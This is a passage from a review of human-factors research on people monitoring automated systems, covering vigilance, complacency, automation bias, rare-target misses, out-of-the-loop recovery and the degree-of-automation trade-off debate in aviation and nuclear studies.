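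The carry-over from steering to watching is the best experimental support for the dependence premise, but it is rather weak. With six people in each group, the difference is only just statistically significant (F = 5.19, with a threshold of 4.96). It also doesn't fit well with the earlier experiment. Kessel and Wickens report that watchers performed almost identically in the two studies. But the watchers in the earlier study had also been steering, and if steering teaches people what to watch for, they should have done better than people who had never steered.

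Kessel and Wickens suggest that alternating between the roles led students to rely too much on what they saw while steering. This could explain why the first five steered less successfully, but not why steering didn't make them better at watching. Perhaps people need to steer without interruption for a while before it helps, or perhaps results from groups this small vary too much to compare across experiments. Someone should repeat the study with more people before a plant or an airline bases its training on it.

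### Was it the feel of the joystick?

The researchers at first attributed the advantage of steering largely to what the students felt in their hands. In the 1977 data, students began moving the stick faster within a second or two of the change, as they tried to keep the cursor under control. Faster movement was modestly correlated with earlier detection. Detections also accumulated quickly and then more slowly, as though a short-lived signal had added to what the students could see. Wickens and Kessel concluded that this signal was proprioception, the sense of how one's own body is positioned and moving, which let the students feel that their hands were working differently.

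Kessel and Wickens tested this idea in a 1978 experiment, which Gawron (2019) describes in *Is Something Wrong?*, a review of research on how people detect failures. People did the tracking task with a joystick that had either 520 grams of resistance or none. If feel was what helped, people should have detected changes less well with the loose stick, which gives the hand less to feel, but they did not.

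Proprioception could still play a part, because people can sense where their hand is even when nothing pushes against it. But the transfer result is another reason to doubt that feel explains everything. Students who had switched from steering to watching got no useful feel from the stick, yet they still did better for having steered. They may have learned how the cursor responds to a given command, which is a small-scale version of what Bainbridge meant by process knowledge. If the benefit came only from feel, we could learn little from the experiments about plant operators, whose work was mostly mental.

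### Pilots who missed faults on the axis they were flying

At about the same time, Ephrath and Curry (1977) found the opposite in *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings*. They studied professional pilots, 15 of them according to Gawron, landing a simulated aircraft in very low visibility. A landing aircraft has to stay in line with the runway (the lateral axis) and descend at the right angle (the longitudinal axis). The autopilot flew both axes, one or neither, and the pilot flew the rest. On some approaches a failure gradually took the aircraft off its path on one axis.

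Pilots detected failures significantly faster on an axis the autopilot was flying than on one they were flying themselves. The only failures they missed were on an axis they were flying by hand.

All of these pilots could fly, so we can't tell from the experiment whether someone who had never learned to fly would have monitored as well. It does show that doing a task can make people worse at judging it while they do it, so being in control does not always help them notice faults.

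Wickens and Kessel knew of an earlier version of the landing study and thought the type of fault explained much of the disagreement. In their own experiment, the cursor began to respond differently, so anyone steering had to change how they steered. In the landing study, the aircraft drifted to one side. A pilot can correct a drift with the same kind of control movements as before, so flying by hand offered little extra evidence that anything had failed. Wickens and Kessel also pointed to a 1969 experiment by Laurence Young, in which monitors took two to five times as long as controllers to detect a change. Young's monitors watched a display controlled by another person, whose adaptation to the fault made it harder to see.

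The engineer William Rouse proposed a more general reconciliation in 1981, which Gawron quotes and finds "eminently plausible". Controlling a system helps a person detect failures if it provides cues that bear directly on the failure and if the workload is low enough for the person to use them. Otherwise, controlling takes attention away from looking for the failure. The cursor task met both conditions fairly well, while a landing in gusty wind, with a fault the pilot could barely feel through the controls, met neither.

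Rouse offered this as a conjecture, which he fitted to results he already knew. It is still useful because it makes testable predictions. If a fault in the landing simulator changed how the aircraft responded to its controls, and the workload was light, pilots flying by hand should notice the fault first.

The condition about cues has better support than the one about workload. Ephrath and Curry separated the effect of workload from that of being in control, and found that being in control had the dominant effect on detection. The Illinois results on workload were inconsistent. The researchers gave people a second task, keeping an unstable marker centred with the other hand. In an early version with three people, Wickens and Kessel found that this increased the advantage of steering. With five people, the advantage stayed about the same. In the experiment with 18, the extra task hurt detection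 more among those who steered than among those who watched.

The kind of extra work may matter more than the amount. In experiments published in 1980, Wickens and Kessel found that mental arithmetic made people worse at detecting faults while they watched, but a second steering task did not. For people who were already steering, it was the second steering task that made detection worse. Micalizzi and Wickens (1980), in *The Application of Additive Factors Methodology to Workload Assessment*, take this to mean that automation may shift a person's workload from acting to perceiving and thinking more than it reduces it. A monitor who seems to have spare capacity may therefore have little left for calculations or paperwork. Micalizzi and Wickens also qualified the group's main finding, writing that the person in control detects failures better "when other factors are held roughly equivalent",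 a condition seldom met in a real cockpit.

Monitors can miss failures fairly often, despite the results of the landing study. Gawron describes a 1968 simulator study by Vreuls and colleagues in which pilots watched an autopilot fly the final approach. The pilots missed 5 of 216 failures when the autopilot pushed the aircraft slowly off course, but 39 of 216 when it stopped working. They missed fewer once the researchers added a caution light. The visibility of a fault may matter at least as much as whether the pilot or the autopilot is flying.

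### Learning faults from pictures of a control panel

These experiments mostly tested whether people notice that something is wrong. The study of 747 pilots showed that a person can notice a fault and still fail to diagnose it. A monitor will often need to do both.

Research on training plant operators deals more directly with diagnosis. Duncan and Shepherd (1975) and Marshall and Shepherd (1981) worked on teaching people to diagnose faults from pictures of control panels. A fault in a process plant usually changes several instrument readings at once, and the combination can identify the fault. People learned to recognise known faults in this way without running the plant. This supports the weaker reading of Bainbridge, in which a monitor needs special training or displays but not experience at the controls. Carol, who has only studied the curves, could competently judge any fault her training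 covered.

This method is limited to faults that someone has anticipated. A trainer cannot include a picture of an unanticipated fault, and a monitor who has learned to match patterns to names may have no name for the new pattern, or may give it the name of a similar-looking fault. Bainbridge likewise wrote that unknown faults cannot be simulated, and that training should therefore teach general strategies instead of specific responses.

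Someone who has run the plant might do better with an unfamiliar fault, because they have seen how a change in one part affects the others and can reason from that. The claim that a monitor must be able to do the job is most plausible for such faults, but the cursor experiments can't support it, because they used only one kind of fault and showed it to everyone beforehand. People who run a plant by hand may also never meet a rare fault. They do gain a better understanding of how the plant normally behaves, but someone would have to test whether that understanding is enough to diagnose an unfamiliar fault, and whether people can get it in any other way.

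People can also take a middle course between running a system and only watching it. Gawron describes an experiment by Kerstholt and Passenier (2000) in which 30 maritime students dealt with disturbances in a ship's systems. Some had a support system that gave advice only after they entered the relevant values themselves, while others had one that diagnosed the problem automatically. The advice was the same, but students with the automatic system took more wrong actions. When the researchers removed both systems, students who had been entering the values solved problems in a more structured way.

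None of these students had to run the ship's systems by hand to get that benefit. They had practised gathering evidence for a diagnosis, which is part of judging, not controlling. The people who learned from pictures of panels also practised judgement. So the practice a monitor needs may be in checking, and running the process may be just one way to get it. If so, the disuse premise still applies, but to the skill of checking. A monitor who accepts every diagnosis from the computer could lose that skill even if they control the plant by hand once a month.

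### Which of the three claims holds up?

The claim that doing a task helps a person judge it has reasonable support, if doing the task teaches cues relevant to the faults in question. There is much less evidence about how large the benefit is outside a laboratory.

In general, a monitor does not need to be currently able to do the task. People who had never steered the cursor could detect changes in how it responded, and people who had never run a plant learned to recognise its known faults. Monitors may still need that ability for unfamiliar faults, where they have to work out from first principles what the system should be doing. This exception could be important, since designers can write alarms for the faults they foresee and are likely to leave the others to the monitor.

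Whether past experience is enough is still open. The students who carried their skill over from steering to watching had been steering earlier the same week. They resemble Ann much more than Bill, and nobody in the experiment had stopped steering for long enough to lose the skill. The students also had only a few hours' experience of the task, whereas a plant operator has years. The operator's knowledge might last longer as a result, but it also has decades in which to fade.

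The cursor task was also perceptual. Students had to see or feel within six seconds that something was moving differently, and a person can learn to do that without being able to explain it. Judging whether a computer has chosen the right moment to start heating a vessel requires knowing what the process is for and what will happen next. This judgement may depend more on having done the work, or it may be easier to teach from a book.

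Researchers could test this by showing the same recorded faults, including some that no training course covers, to current operators, people who stopped running the process one, five and ten years ago, and trained monitors who have never run it. If former operators' judgement declines the longer they have been away, and declines most on the unfamiliar faults, that would support Bainbridge's stronger claim where it matters most. If the trained monitors judge even the unfamiliar faults as well as current operators do, plant managers could stop worrying about whether monitors can run the process and concentrate on how well they are trained to check it.

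## Can people keep watch over a machine that rarely fails?

A monitor who knows exactly how a batch should run will still miss a fault if they are not paying attention when it happens. Bainbridge held that people cannot watch for rare faults for long. She based this on experiments in which people only watched. But most monitors also have other work, and later research found that this work has a large effect on what they miss.

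### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, radar operators on anti-submarine patrols sometimes missed the faint echoes they were looking for. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of their job. A pointer moved round a blank dial in equal steps, one per second, but made a double step twelve times every half-hour, at irregular intervals. Servicemen watched it for two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double step. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth reported that they missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and 26% in the second. The miss rate then levelled off, at 27% in the third half-hour and 28% in the fourth.

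Psychologists call this fall over time in how well people detect rare signals the vigilance decrement. They have reproduced it in many laboratory studies, and most of the drop often occurs within the first 15 minutes.

Mackworth's volunteers still caught more than seven in ten double steps at the end of two hours, so his figures support a milder claim than Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching. That detection rate may be good enough for a fault that stays visible until someone sees it, but not for one that shows briefly and only once. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (Sharpe, 2025) argues that perfect sustained attention is impossible for people even in theory. A well-designed plant should not depend on it, but its designers do need to know how often the people monitoring it will miss something.

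Psychologists disagree about why people get worse at keeping watch. Grier and colleagues (2003) point out that people rate watchkeeping tasks as mentally demanding on a standard workload questionnaire. This counts against the idea that people switch off because watching is too easy, and fits the view that watching uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. Other researchers think people's minds wander, either because the task is monotonous or because they judge that their attention would be better spent elsewhere.

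Mackworth's own remedies do not settle whether monitors tire or get bored. In a short history of vigilance research, Noyes lists these remedies as rest breaks, shorter spells on watch, feedback and, in the short term, amphetamines. Breaks should help a person whose resources have run down. Feedback also works, though it gives nobody a rest, which suggests that motivation plays some part. The difference matters to a plant manager, who would need to relieve a tired monitor but give a bored one a reason to keep looking.

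### Missed callouts in the cockpit

People who monitor machines outside the laboratory rarely watch for two hours at a stretch. *Vigilance impossible* (Casner and Schooler, 2015) studied the same 16 Boeing 747 pilots whose flying skills Casner and colleagues had tested. On some simulated flights, another pilot flew while the participant monitored. Monitoring included making a standard spoken callout as the aircraft descended to each assigned altitude. The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25%, and only one pilot made all nine callouts. They did not get worse during a watch, though the watches averaged only 16.5 minutes.

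Interruptions made pilots much more likely to miss callouts. Pilots made 82% of callouts when they were free to monitor, but only 42% when they were talking or operating equipment. Still, they were free for 20 of the 35 callouts they missed, so interruptions cannot be the whole explanation.

Pilots also reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 36% of the times an experimenter asked. During the approach to the airport, they mostly let their minds wander in the gaps between altitude instructions, where it did little harm. The earlier part of the descent had no such gaps, but their minds wandered anyway and they missed callouts.

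A callout is a routine task the pilot expects, so missing one is more like forgetting an errand than overlooking a rare fault. Some pilots may even have noticed the altitude but not spoken. Still, the study shows that even without a long watch to tire them, experienced people miss things they are supposed to monitor.

### When automation takes one task out of three

In the early 1990s, Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues began testing how people monitor automation while doing something else. In a computer flight simulation, participants kept a target centred with a joystick, moved fuel between tanks to hold the right levels, and watched four engine gauges for abnormal readings. Gawron, citing a 1996 summary of this work, reports that people detected 70% of the engine faults when they did all three tasks by hand. When automation handled the engines and left people to catch what it missed,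 they detected under 40%. Pilots did somewhat better but still detected under 60%.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, looked for the conditions that produce this drop. They ran two experiments with 40 people, who each completed four half-hour sessions. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe in more detail what appears to be the first experiment, which had 24 participants.

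The engines developed 16 faults every ten minutes. When the automation caught one, a red light came on and the computer fixed it. When the automation missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on while the pointer on the gauge moved away from its normal position, and the participant had ten seconds to press the right key. For some participants, the automation caught the same number of faults in every ten-minute block, either 14 or 9. For others, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next.

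People with the alternating automation soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed, while people with constant automation caught far fewer. The difference was clear after about 20 minutes. Near the end, the researchers switched the automation off for 20 minutes. The constant group then improved but still caught fewer faults than the alternating group.

Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it, and keep that view as long as the device behaves the same way. Automation that alternates between reliable and unreliable periods keeps disrupting that view. The experiment's design may also have hidden failures from people who weren't looking, because a fault that nobody caught cleared after ten seconds. Someone who missed it could easily go on believing that the automation was working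 properly.

That might help explain why people in the constant group detected about the same proportion of faults whether their automation missed two or seven every ten minutes, a result that surprised the researchers. The finding may not be general, because Gawron describes another experiment from the same research group in which people detected fewer failures the more reliable the automation was.

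In the second experiment, people had only the gauges to watch, and they detected the automation's failures very efficiently even when its reliability was constant. So the people with three tasks could presumably read the gauges well enough, but their attention was on the joystick and the fuel, partly because the researchers had told them to focus on those two tasks. Some of their apparent complacency may have been obedience, although the researchers had also warned them that the automation was not fully reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed. But both reliability groups got the same instructions, so obedience can't explain why the constant group did so much worse.

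### One failure in half an hour

An automatic system that misses two faults every ten minutes is far less reliable than an autopilot. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to real conditions by having the automation fail just once in a half-hour session. People who also had the joystick and fuel tasks were more likely to miss the failure than people who only watched the same gauges. Those with the extra tasks were also more likely to miss it in the last ten minutes than in the first ten, so busy people can show a vigilance decrement too. Such an experiment yields only one hit or miss per person, so its estimates are rough.

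In *Thoughts in Flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) studied what people think about when a reliable machine frees their attention. They asked 18 Boeing 747 pilots to fly an arrival into New York in a simulator, and questioned each pilot eight times about their thoughts. The autopilot always steered, but pilots could either let the computer plan and manage the descent or do the planning themselves.

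| Pilots' thoughts | Pilot planned the descent | Computer planned the descent |
|---|---|---|
| The task at hand | 50% | 27% |
| The flight more broadly, such as planning ahead | 29% | 56% |
| Something unrelated to the flight | 21% | 18% |

Pilots who left the descent to the computer thought further ahead, as designers hope, and daydreamed no more than the others. The comparison is loose because pilots chose the level of automation themselves and only 24 of the 144 answers came from the lower level. Daydreaming depended more on how the flight was going than on the level of automation. Unrelated thoughts made up 21% of answers when the pilot was on course to meet the next altitude and speed target, and 7% when the pilot was about to miss one. The share was highest, at 25%, when pilots were not handling the automation.

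These pilots concentrated most once they were already in difficulty. Relaxing when a flight seems to be going well is understandable, but part of a monitor's job is to notice when such a flight has a problem.

### Complacency and automation bias

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research on two related failures. Complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants because it has been reliable. Automation bias means following an automated aid's wrong advice, or missing a problem the aid doesn't flag. For example, a pilot shows automation bias by shutting down a healthy engine because the warning system reports a fire, or by overlooking a real fire because the system gives no warning.

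Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency and following a machine's wrong advice overlap, and that attention is central to both. Complacency is mostly a failure to look. A person who accepts a wrong diagnosis has often not checked the readings behind it, or has looked at them without taking them in, though people can also follow wrong advice because they defer to the machine after looking.

Researchers found complacency in both experts and novices, mainly when other tasks competed for their attention, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias also affected experts, and it occurred in teams as well as individuals. Neither training nor instructions prevented it, though a warning can still reduce errors. But there is little evidence that a company can rely on telling its monitors to stay alert.

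### How little checking is too little?

A busy person should look less often at a machine that rarely fails. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised this objection in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). They argued that a missed fault does not prove complacency, because even someone who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault occurs. To show that someone was complacent, a researcher has to work out how often they should have looked and show that they looked less often.

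A simple rule gives a rough standard. A check is worth making if

*fault rate × chance of catching the fault × harm avoided > cost of the check*

Suppose a check catches 80% of faults. If 20% of items are faulty, the check is worthwhile when the harm from a missed fault is more than about six times the cost of the check. If 1% are faulty, the harm has to be more than 125 times the cost. Checking less as the machine improves is therefore sensible when a missed fault means a dented tin, but reckless when it means a cracked turbine blade. This calculation leaves out the cost of false alarms and assumes that the monitor knows the fault rate, which is difficult to estimate once they stop checking.

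To show that checking has fallen too far, researchers could record where people look and compare this with such a standard. They could also raise the fault rate or the stakes and see whether people check more. The gauge experiment comes fairly close to this second test. People whose automation missed seven faults per block had much more reason to look than people whose automation missed two, but they did not detect a larger share of the missed faults.

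The alternating group caught far more of the faults without doing significantly worse at steering or managing fuel, so the constant group could apparently have looked more often with little harm to their other tasks. This is further good evidence that the constant group checked too little, although volunteers in a laboratory face no real danger when a simulated engine fails.

### Why doubts lose credibility as the machine improves

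Suppose a checker inspects a machine's output and flags 80% of faulty items and 5% of sound ones. The machine then improves, and the share of its items that are faulty falls from 20% to 1%, while the checker's two rates stay the same.

| Per 1,000 items | 20% faulty | 1% faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty items | 200 | 10 |
| Faulty items flagged | 160 | 8 |
| Sound items flagged | 40 | about 50 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | about 14% |

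A flag is 16 times as likely on a faulty item as on a sound one (80% against 5%), so it multiplies the odds of a fault by 16. It raises them from 1:4 to 4:1 with the old machine, but only from 1:99 to 16:99 with the new one, which is still about six to one against a fault.

Anyone who judges the checker by the share of flags that are right will think the checker has become much worse. The checker may think so too, and start to assume that a suspicious item is probably fine. The same arithmetic applies to any source that improves, including an AI system whose writing people review.

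The checker can restore their reputation by flagging only the most suspicious items, but would then miss more faults. In the standard model of detection, the checker's levels of suspicion for sound and faulty items form two overlapping bell curves, and the checker flags everything above some threshold. If the curves are equally wide, a checker who wants 80% of their flags to be right again has to raise the threshold so far that they catch only about 22% of the faults.

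Research on visual search suggests that people move their threshold in this direction. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in pictures of overlapping objects, much as an airport screener searches a bag. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. Wolfe and his colleagues later found that people searching for rare targets also gave fewer false alarms, as we would expect if they had become more reluctant to say "yes" rather than worse at telling targets from clutter.

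Fleck and Mitroff (2007) offered a less worrying explanation. They found that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer, so many of the misses may have come from hasty key presses. But Wolfe's group then found that in harder searches people still missed many rare targets, even when they could correct themselves.

Professionals have shown the effect too. Newly trained airport screeners missed more targets when targets were rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped test mammograms into radiologists' ordinary work, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers. Radiologists who read the same cases in a session where half the patients had cancer missed about 12%. The two settings also differed in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

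Customers are still better off with the new machine, even if the checker becomes reluctant to flag anything. With the old machine, the checker let through 40 faulty items in every 1,000. With the new one, a checker who keeps the old threshold lets through 2, and a reluctant one lets through about 8. But the reluctant checker catches only about two faults in every 1,000 items, so a manager could reasonably ask whether to keep paying someone to check.

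## Do people who only watch recover worse when the machine fails?

An operator who notices a fault at once still has to deal with it. According to Bainbridge's current-state premise, someone who has only been watching lacks an up-to-date understanding of what the plant is doing, and so has to build one while the plant is malfunctioning.

Researchers now describe someone who only watches a machine as "out of the loop". The loop is the cycle of reading a system's state, acting on it and seeing the result. When a machine acts instead, the person has less need to follow the state closely and may lose track of it.

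### Asking people what is going on

Situation awareness is the closest thing to the running picture that researchers measure. It means perceiving what is happening in a system, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. In the best-known method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, researchers stop a simulation, blank the displays and ask questions. They might ask a plant operator whether a certain valve is open, why the pressure is falling, and whether a tank will overflow in the next five minutes. They then compare the answers with what was happening in the simulation.

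Stopping the simulation interrupts the work, and operators who expect questions may start memorising readings. Blanking the displays also makes the questions a test of memory, though a good operator may know where to find a reading without remembering it. Some researchers therefore ask questions while the displays stay on. The results also depend on which questions are asked. Bainbridge's furnace operators mostly remembered conclusions, such as which furnace would change next, so a test of meter readings would have underestimated what they knew.

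### When an expert system stops helping

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules to make or recommend decisions. They compared levels of automation that left people with more or less control over the decisions. Then the expert system failed, and people had to decide for themselves.

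Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept, and intermediate levels of automation seemed to preserve awareness better than full automation.

Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason for the loss was that people had switched from working things out to passively taking them in. They also considered that people might stop paying attention because they trust the system, or might get less feedback from it. Memory research has found a similar "generation effect", in which people remember material better if they produce it themselves than if they only read it. Someone can approve a route without thinking about where they are, which they would have to do to choose one. If passivity is the cause, telling people to watch more carefully would not fully solve the problem.

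The loss Endsley and Kiris reported was a delay in making decisions. A delay of a few seconds may be serious in an aircraft near the ground but trivial in a paper mill. We also can't infer from this delay how long people need to regain a full understanding of what a complicated system is doing.

### A lost picture or a lost skill?

An operator can take over badly because they don't know the state of the plant or because they have forgotten how to run it. Teaching slides from NASA make this distinction in their list of reasons people cope badly with unexpected failures: failing to notice that something is wrong, failing to understand what is wrong, and "de-skilling".

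Operators can lose track of what a plant is doing much faster than they lose skill, and they can recover from it faster too. An operator can lose track during a single conversation and catch up by studying the displays. The manual operators Bainbridge described allowed a quarter to half an hour before each shift to catch up. Skill fades over months of disuse, and studying the displays does not restore it.

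Because of this difference, an experiment that trains and tests people on the same day gives evidence about the lost picture but almost none about skill fade. In a real plant, the two are harder to separate. One way to do it would be to brief operators thoroughly on the plant's state just before they take over. If they then perform well, they had lost the picture, but if they still struggle, they have probably lost skill or process knowledge.

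The losses can also make each other worse. An operator needs process knowledge to interpret the readings, so someone whose knowledge has faded will take longer to regain an understanding of the plant's current state. Ten minutes may be enough time for a plant's first generation of monitors to take over, but too little for their successors.

### Does more automation mean a harder fall?

Machines can take over different parts of a task. In a hospital, a machine might draw attention to a patient's symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or run the pump that delivers the drug. It can also act more or less independently at each stage. For example, it might offer a doctor several treatments to choose from, or start one unless the doctor objects. The degree of automation rises as machines take on later stages or act more independently.

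In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They wanted to know whether more automation improves performance while it works but worsens performance when it fails. They called this the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder.

Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the researchers worked with rankings. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by performance, counting two conditions as tied if they did not differ significantly. They then calculated how well the two rankings agreed, using a measure called Kendall's tau. Without ties, the formula is

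*tau = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs*

A tau of +1 means that every increase in automation went with better performance, and −1 means that every increase went with worse performance.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Results as automation increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 12 better, 3 no relation, 1 worse |
| Performance after taking over from failed automation | 9 | −0.34 | 5 worse, 4 not worse |
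| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 worse, 4 no relation, 2 better |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 6 lower, 4 no relation, 2 higher |

The benefit in routine work is clear, but the evidence on failures is weaker. The researchers used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the expected direction. In ordinary two-sided tests, the results for failures and situation awareness would both miss the usual 5% significance threshold. But many of the experiments were small, so counting every non-significant difference as a tie probably hid some real effects.

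Rankings also don't measure the size of an effect. An experiment in which automation slowed people by half a second and one in which it made them crash could both score −1. A designer weighing frequent small benefits against rare large losses needs to know the sizes, which the meta-analysis cannot provide.

The researchers found a much sharper trade-off in experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. Across these six experiments, average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a failure. This fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation, because a person who still has to choose must still think about the situation. However, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and members of the same team had run both. It is plausible that the change from analysing to choosing matters, but the −0.90 figure is weak support for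 it.

A higher score on a situation awareness test does not guarantee better recovery after a failure either. In the ranking of results from Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), awareness improved with more automation (+0.60), while recovery was almost unrelated to the amount of automation (+0.03).

### Eight crews and a stuck valve

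Most of the 18 experiments tested students on simplified tasks, and only three used experts such as pilots or air traffic controllers. Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether such data could support design decisions for complex workplaces in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018). They then reported a test with licensed nuclear operators in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020).

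Eight crews of three worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the control room and the behaviour of the whole plant. They used a computerised system that helped them carry out operating procedures. Each crew worked under four conditions, one manual and three with increasing degrees of automation.

Each scenario began with a test of the system that relieves excess pressure in the plant. Over about half an hour, the crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves and checked that the relief valves these controlled had closed. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open, so the automated procedure could not continue. The crew could solve the problem by closing a separate block valve.

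The problem then came back twice. First, a disturbance such as a leak or a failed pump triggered the relief system. Later, the reactor shut down automatically and the relief system operated again. Each time, the crew needed to close the block valve quickly to avoid losing coolant. The solution was not obvious, and some crews never found it.

The researchers measured the crews' response times, task performance and workload. They measured situation awareness after each scenario to avoid interrupting the work with questions. Operators rated how important eight process parameters, such as temperatures or pressures, had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts on the plant.

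Situation awareness by this measure rose with the degree of automation, which accounted for about 30% of the variation in scores. The lumberjack effect predicts the opposite. The researchers found no reliable effect on workload or on how well crews dealt with the failure. But the operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems and poorer cooperation with the system as automation increased.

### The condition that was missing

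In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that a valve had failed but the procedure system had not. The lumberjack effect concerns people who have relied on an aid that then fails. They argued that testing it required a condition in which the procedure system suddenly became unavailable or made a mistake, such as suggesting a wrong step or failing to alert the crew to a critical state of the relief system. If a system helps people manage faults and keeps working, more help from it could easily improve their performance.

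Their objection is convincing when the system gives wrong advice. If the system reports that the stuck valve is closed, a crew following it has to discover the error before they can deal with the valve. The experiment doesn't show whether more automation makes such errors harder to discover.

The objection is less convincing for take-overs in general. The automated procedure could not get past the stuck valve, so the crew had to find their own solution. This is much like Bainbridge's take-over, in which the operator deals with whatever the machine cannot. Slides on the lumberjack effect presented at the National Academies in 2021 also list a stuck hydraulic valve as an example of automation failure.

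Wickens and colleagues also pointed out that the experiment did not measure routine performance. It could therefore test only half of the proposed trade-off, in which automation improves routine work but makes failures worse.

Their criticism of the awareness measure matters most for Bainbridge's premise. An operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. The running picture consists largely of facts like whether the valve is open, and the questionnaire did not ask about them. Jamieson and Skraaning have defended the questionnaire by arguing that crews dealt with the valve throughout the scenario and so were not rating its importance in the abstract. Even so, the higher scores are weak evidence that crews with more automation better understood the plant's current state.

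Wickens and colleagues also suspected that eight crews were too few to reveal a difference in performance. In a simple comparison of two conditions, a sample of eight has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is large, more than about 1.1 times the standard deviation of the differences between conditions. Jamieson and Skraaning responded in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) by adding data from two more scenarios. They still found no effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70), and kept their sceptical conclusion. The extra data make a large effect less likely, but a smaller one could still matter in a nuclear plant.

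However, adding scenarios does not solve the problem of surprise. A real operator may meet a stuck valve once in a career, but each crew met one under all four conditions and had reason to expect another after the first. Only a crew's first scenario resembles an unexpected failure, which leaves about two crews per condition in the original experiment.

### Taking the aid away

*Fault management in supervisory control* (Kerstholt and Passenier, 2000) reports a maritime experiment that did take away people's aid, although it used students instead of trained crews. While they had an aid, students took more wrong actions with the automatic tool than with the one that made them enter the values first.

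After the tools were removed, the students who had used the automatic one solved problems in a less structured way, but they did not perform worse. This supports the idea that automation changes how people think about a problem. A less structured approach might cause trouble with a more complicated fault, but the students' results do not show that.

Removing a tool is also a mild kind of failure, because people can see that it is gone and know they have to do the work themselves. They get no such signal when the tool stays on the screen and recommends the wrong action.

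### What counts as a failure of automation?

Much of this dispute depends on what "the automation failed" means. Skraaning and Jamieson, in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), argued that researchers had sometimes defined failure too narrowly and sometimes too broadly. They drew on three aviation safety events to show that the narrow definition leaves out important cases, and proposed a classification with three main kinds of automation failure:

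- **Elementary failures:** the automation itself loses a function, for example because of a programming error or a loss of power.
- **Systemic failures:** the automation runs into trouble because of how it is connected to other parts of the system. A faulty sensor might feed it false readings, for example, and it might respond to them exactly as its designers intended.
- **Breakdowns in interaction:** the automation is badly matched to the people using it, for example because it changes its mode of operation without making this clear.

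Under this classification, the stuck valve can count as an automation failure even though the procedure system worked as designed. This seems right from the operator's point of view, since operators have to deal with the problem whichever component caused it. But even with this broader definition, the nuclear experiment does not test every kind of failure.

The operator's position depends on what fails. If a controller loses power and an alarm reports it, the operator knows they must take over and mainly needs to know the plant's current state. If a sensor gives a false reading, it may mislead the operator as well as the automation, because both rely on it. If a pump breaks while the automation keeps working, the automation may still help the operator. There is little reason to expect more automation to affect recovery in the same way in all these cases.

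Researchers have tested some kinds of failure much more than others. Kanaan and Donmez, who reviewed 164 studies of automation in road vehicles as part of the 2024 debate, found only two that used systemic failures. In *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), Mumaw thought that specialists in human performance should concentrate on how well an interface shows what the automation is doing, whether it has failed or is working as designed. Interface quality could also explain some of the conflicting results, because a clear display lets people who have lost track of the situation quickly understand it again.

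### Crews with alarms, procedures and colleagues

There is no good evidence that more automation makes trained crews worse at recovering from a plant fault while their aid still works. The nuclear experiment is too small to rule this out, but it shows no sign of a large effect. The laboratory evidence and the operators' complaints are reasons to worry about recovery when the aid itself gives wrong information, and the nuclear experiment does not lessen that worry.

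A little evidence comes from experts whose aid did fail. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested 20 air traffic controllers with a system that warned of aircraft on conflicting paths. When the system worked, the controllers did better with it than without it. When it was unreliable, they tended to do worse than by hand, but this difference could easily have been due to chance (p = .14).

Bainbridge's premise also needs a condition, because a person who is not in control can keep a good picture of the system's current state if they use the attention that automation frees to follow it. The 747 pilots who let the computer plan their descent thought more about the later stages of the flight. Research on automated driving suggests that drivers who turn to other tasks become less aware of the traffic than people driving manually. The nuclear crews also had plenty of other work, but it concerned the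 same plant, which may have helped them keep track of it.

Alarms and written procedures can partly make up for an operator's incomplete understanding of the system. An alarm shows the operator where to start looking, and a procedure lets them act before they fully understand what happened. Both work best for faults that designers anticipated, and several faults at once can overwhelm them. In another experiment by Kerstholt and Passenier, 39 maritime students faced multiple disturbances, some of them false alarms. The students tended to handle disturbances one at a time, even when one was spreading to other parts of the ship. False alarms also made them slower to solve the problems.

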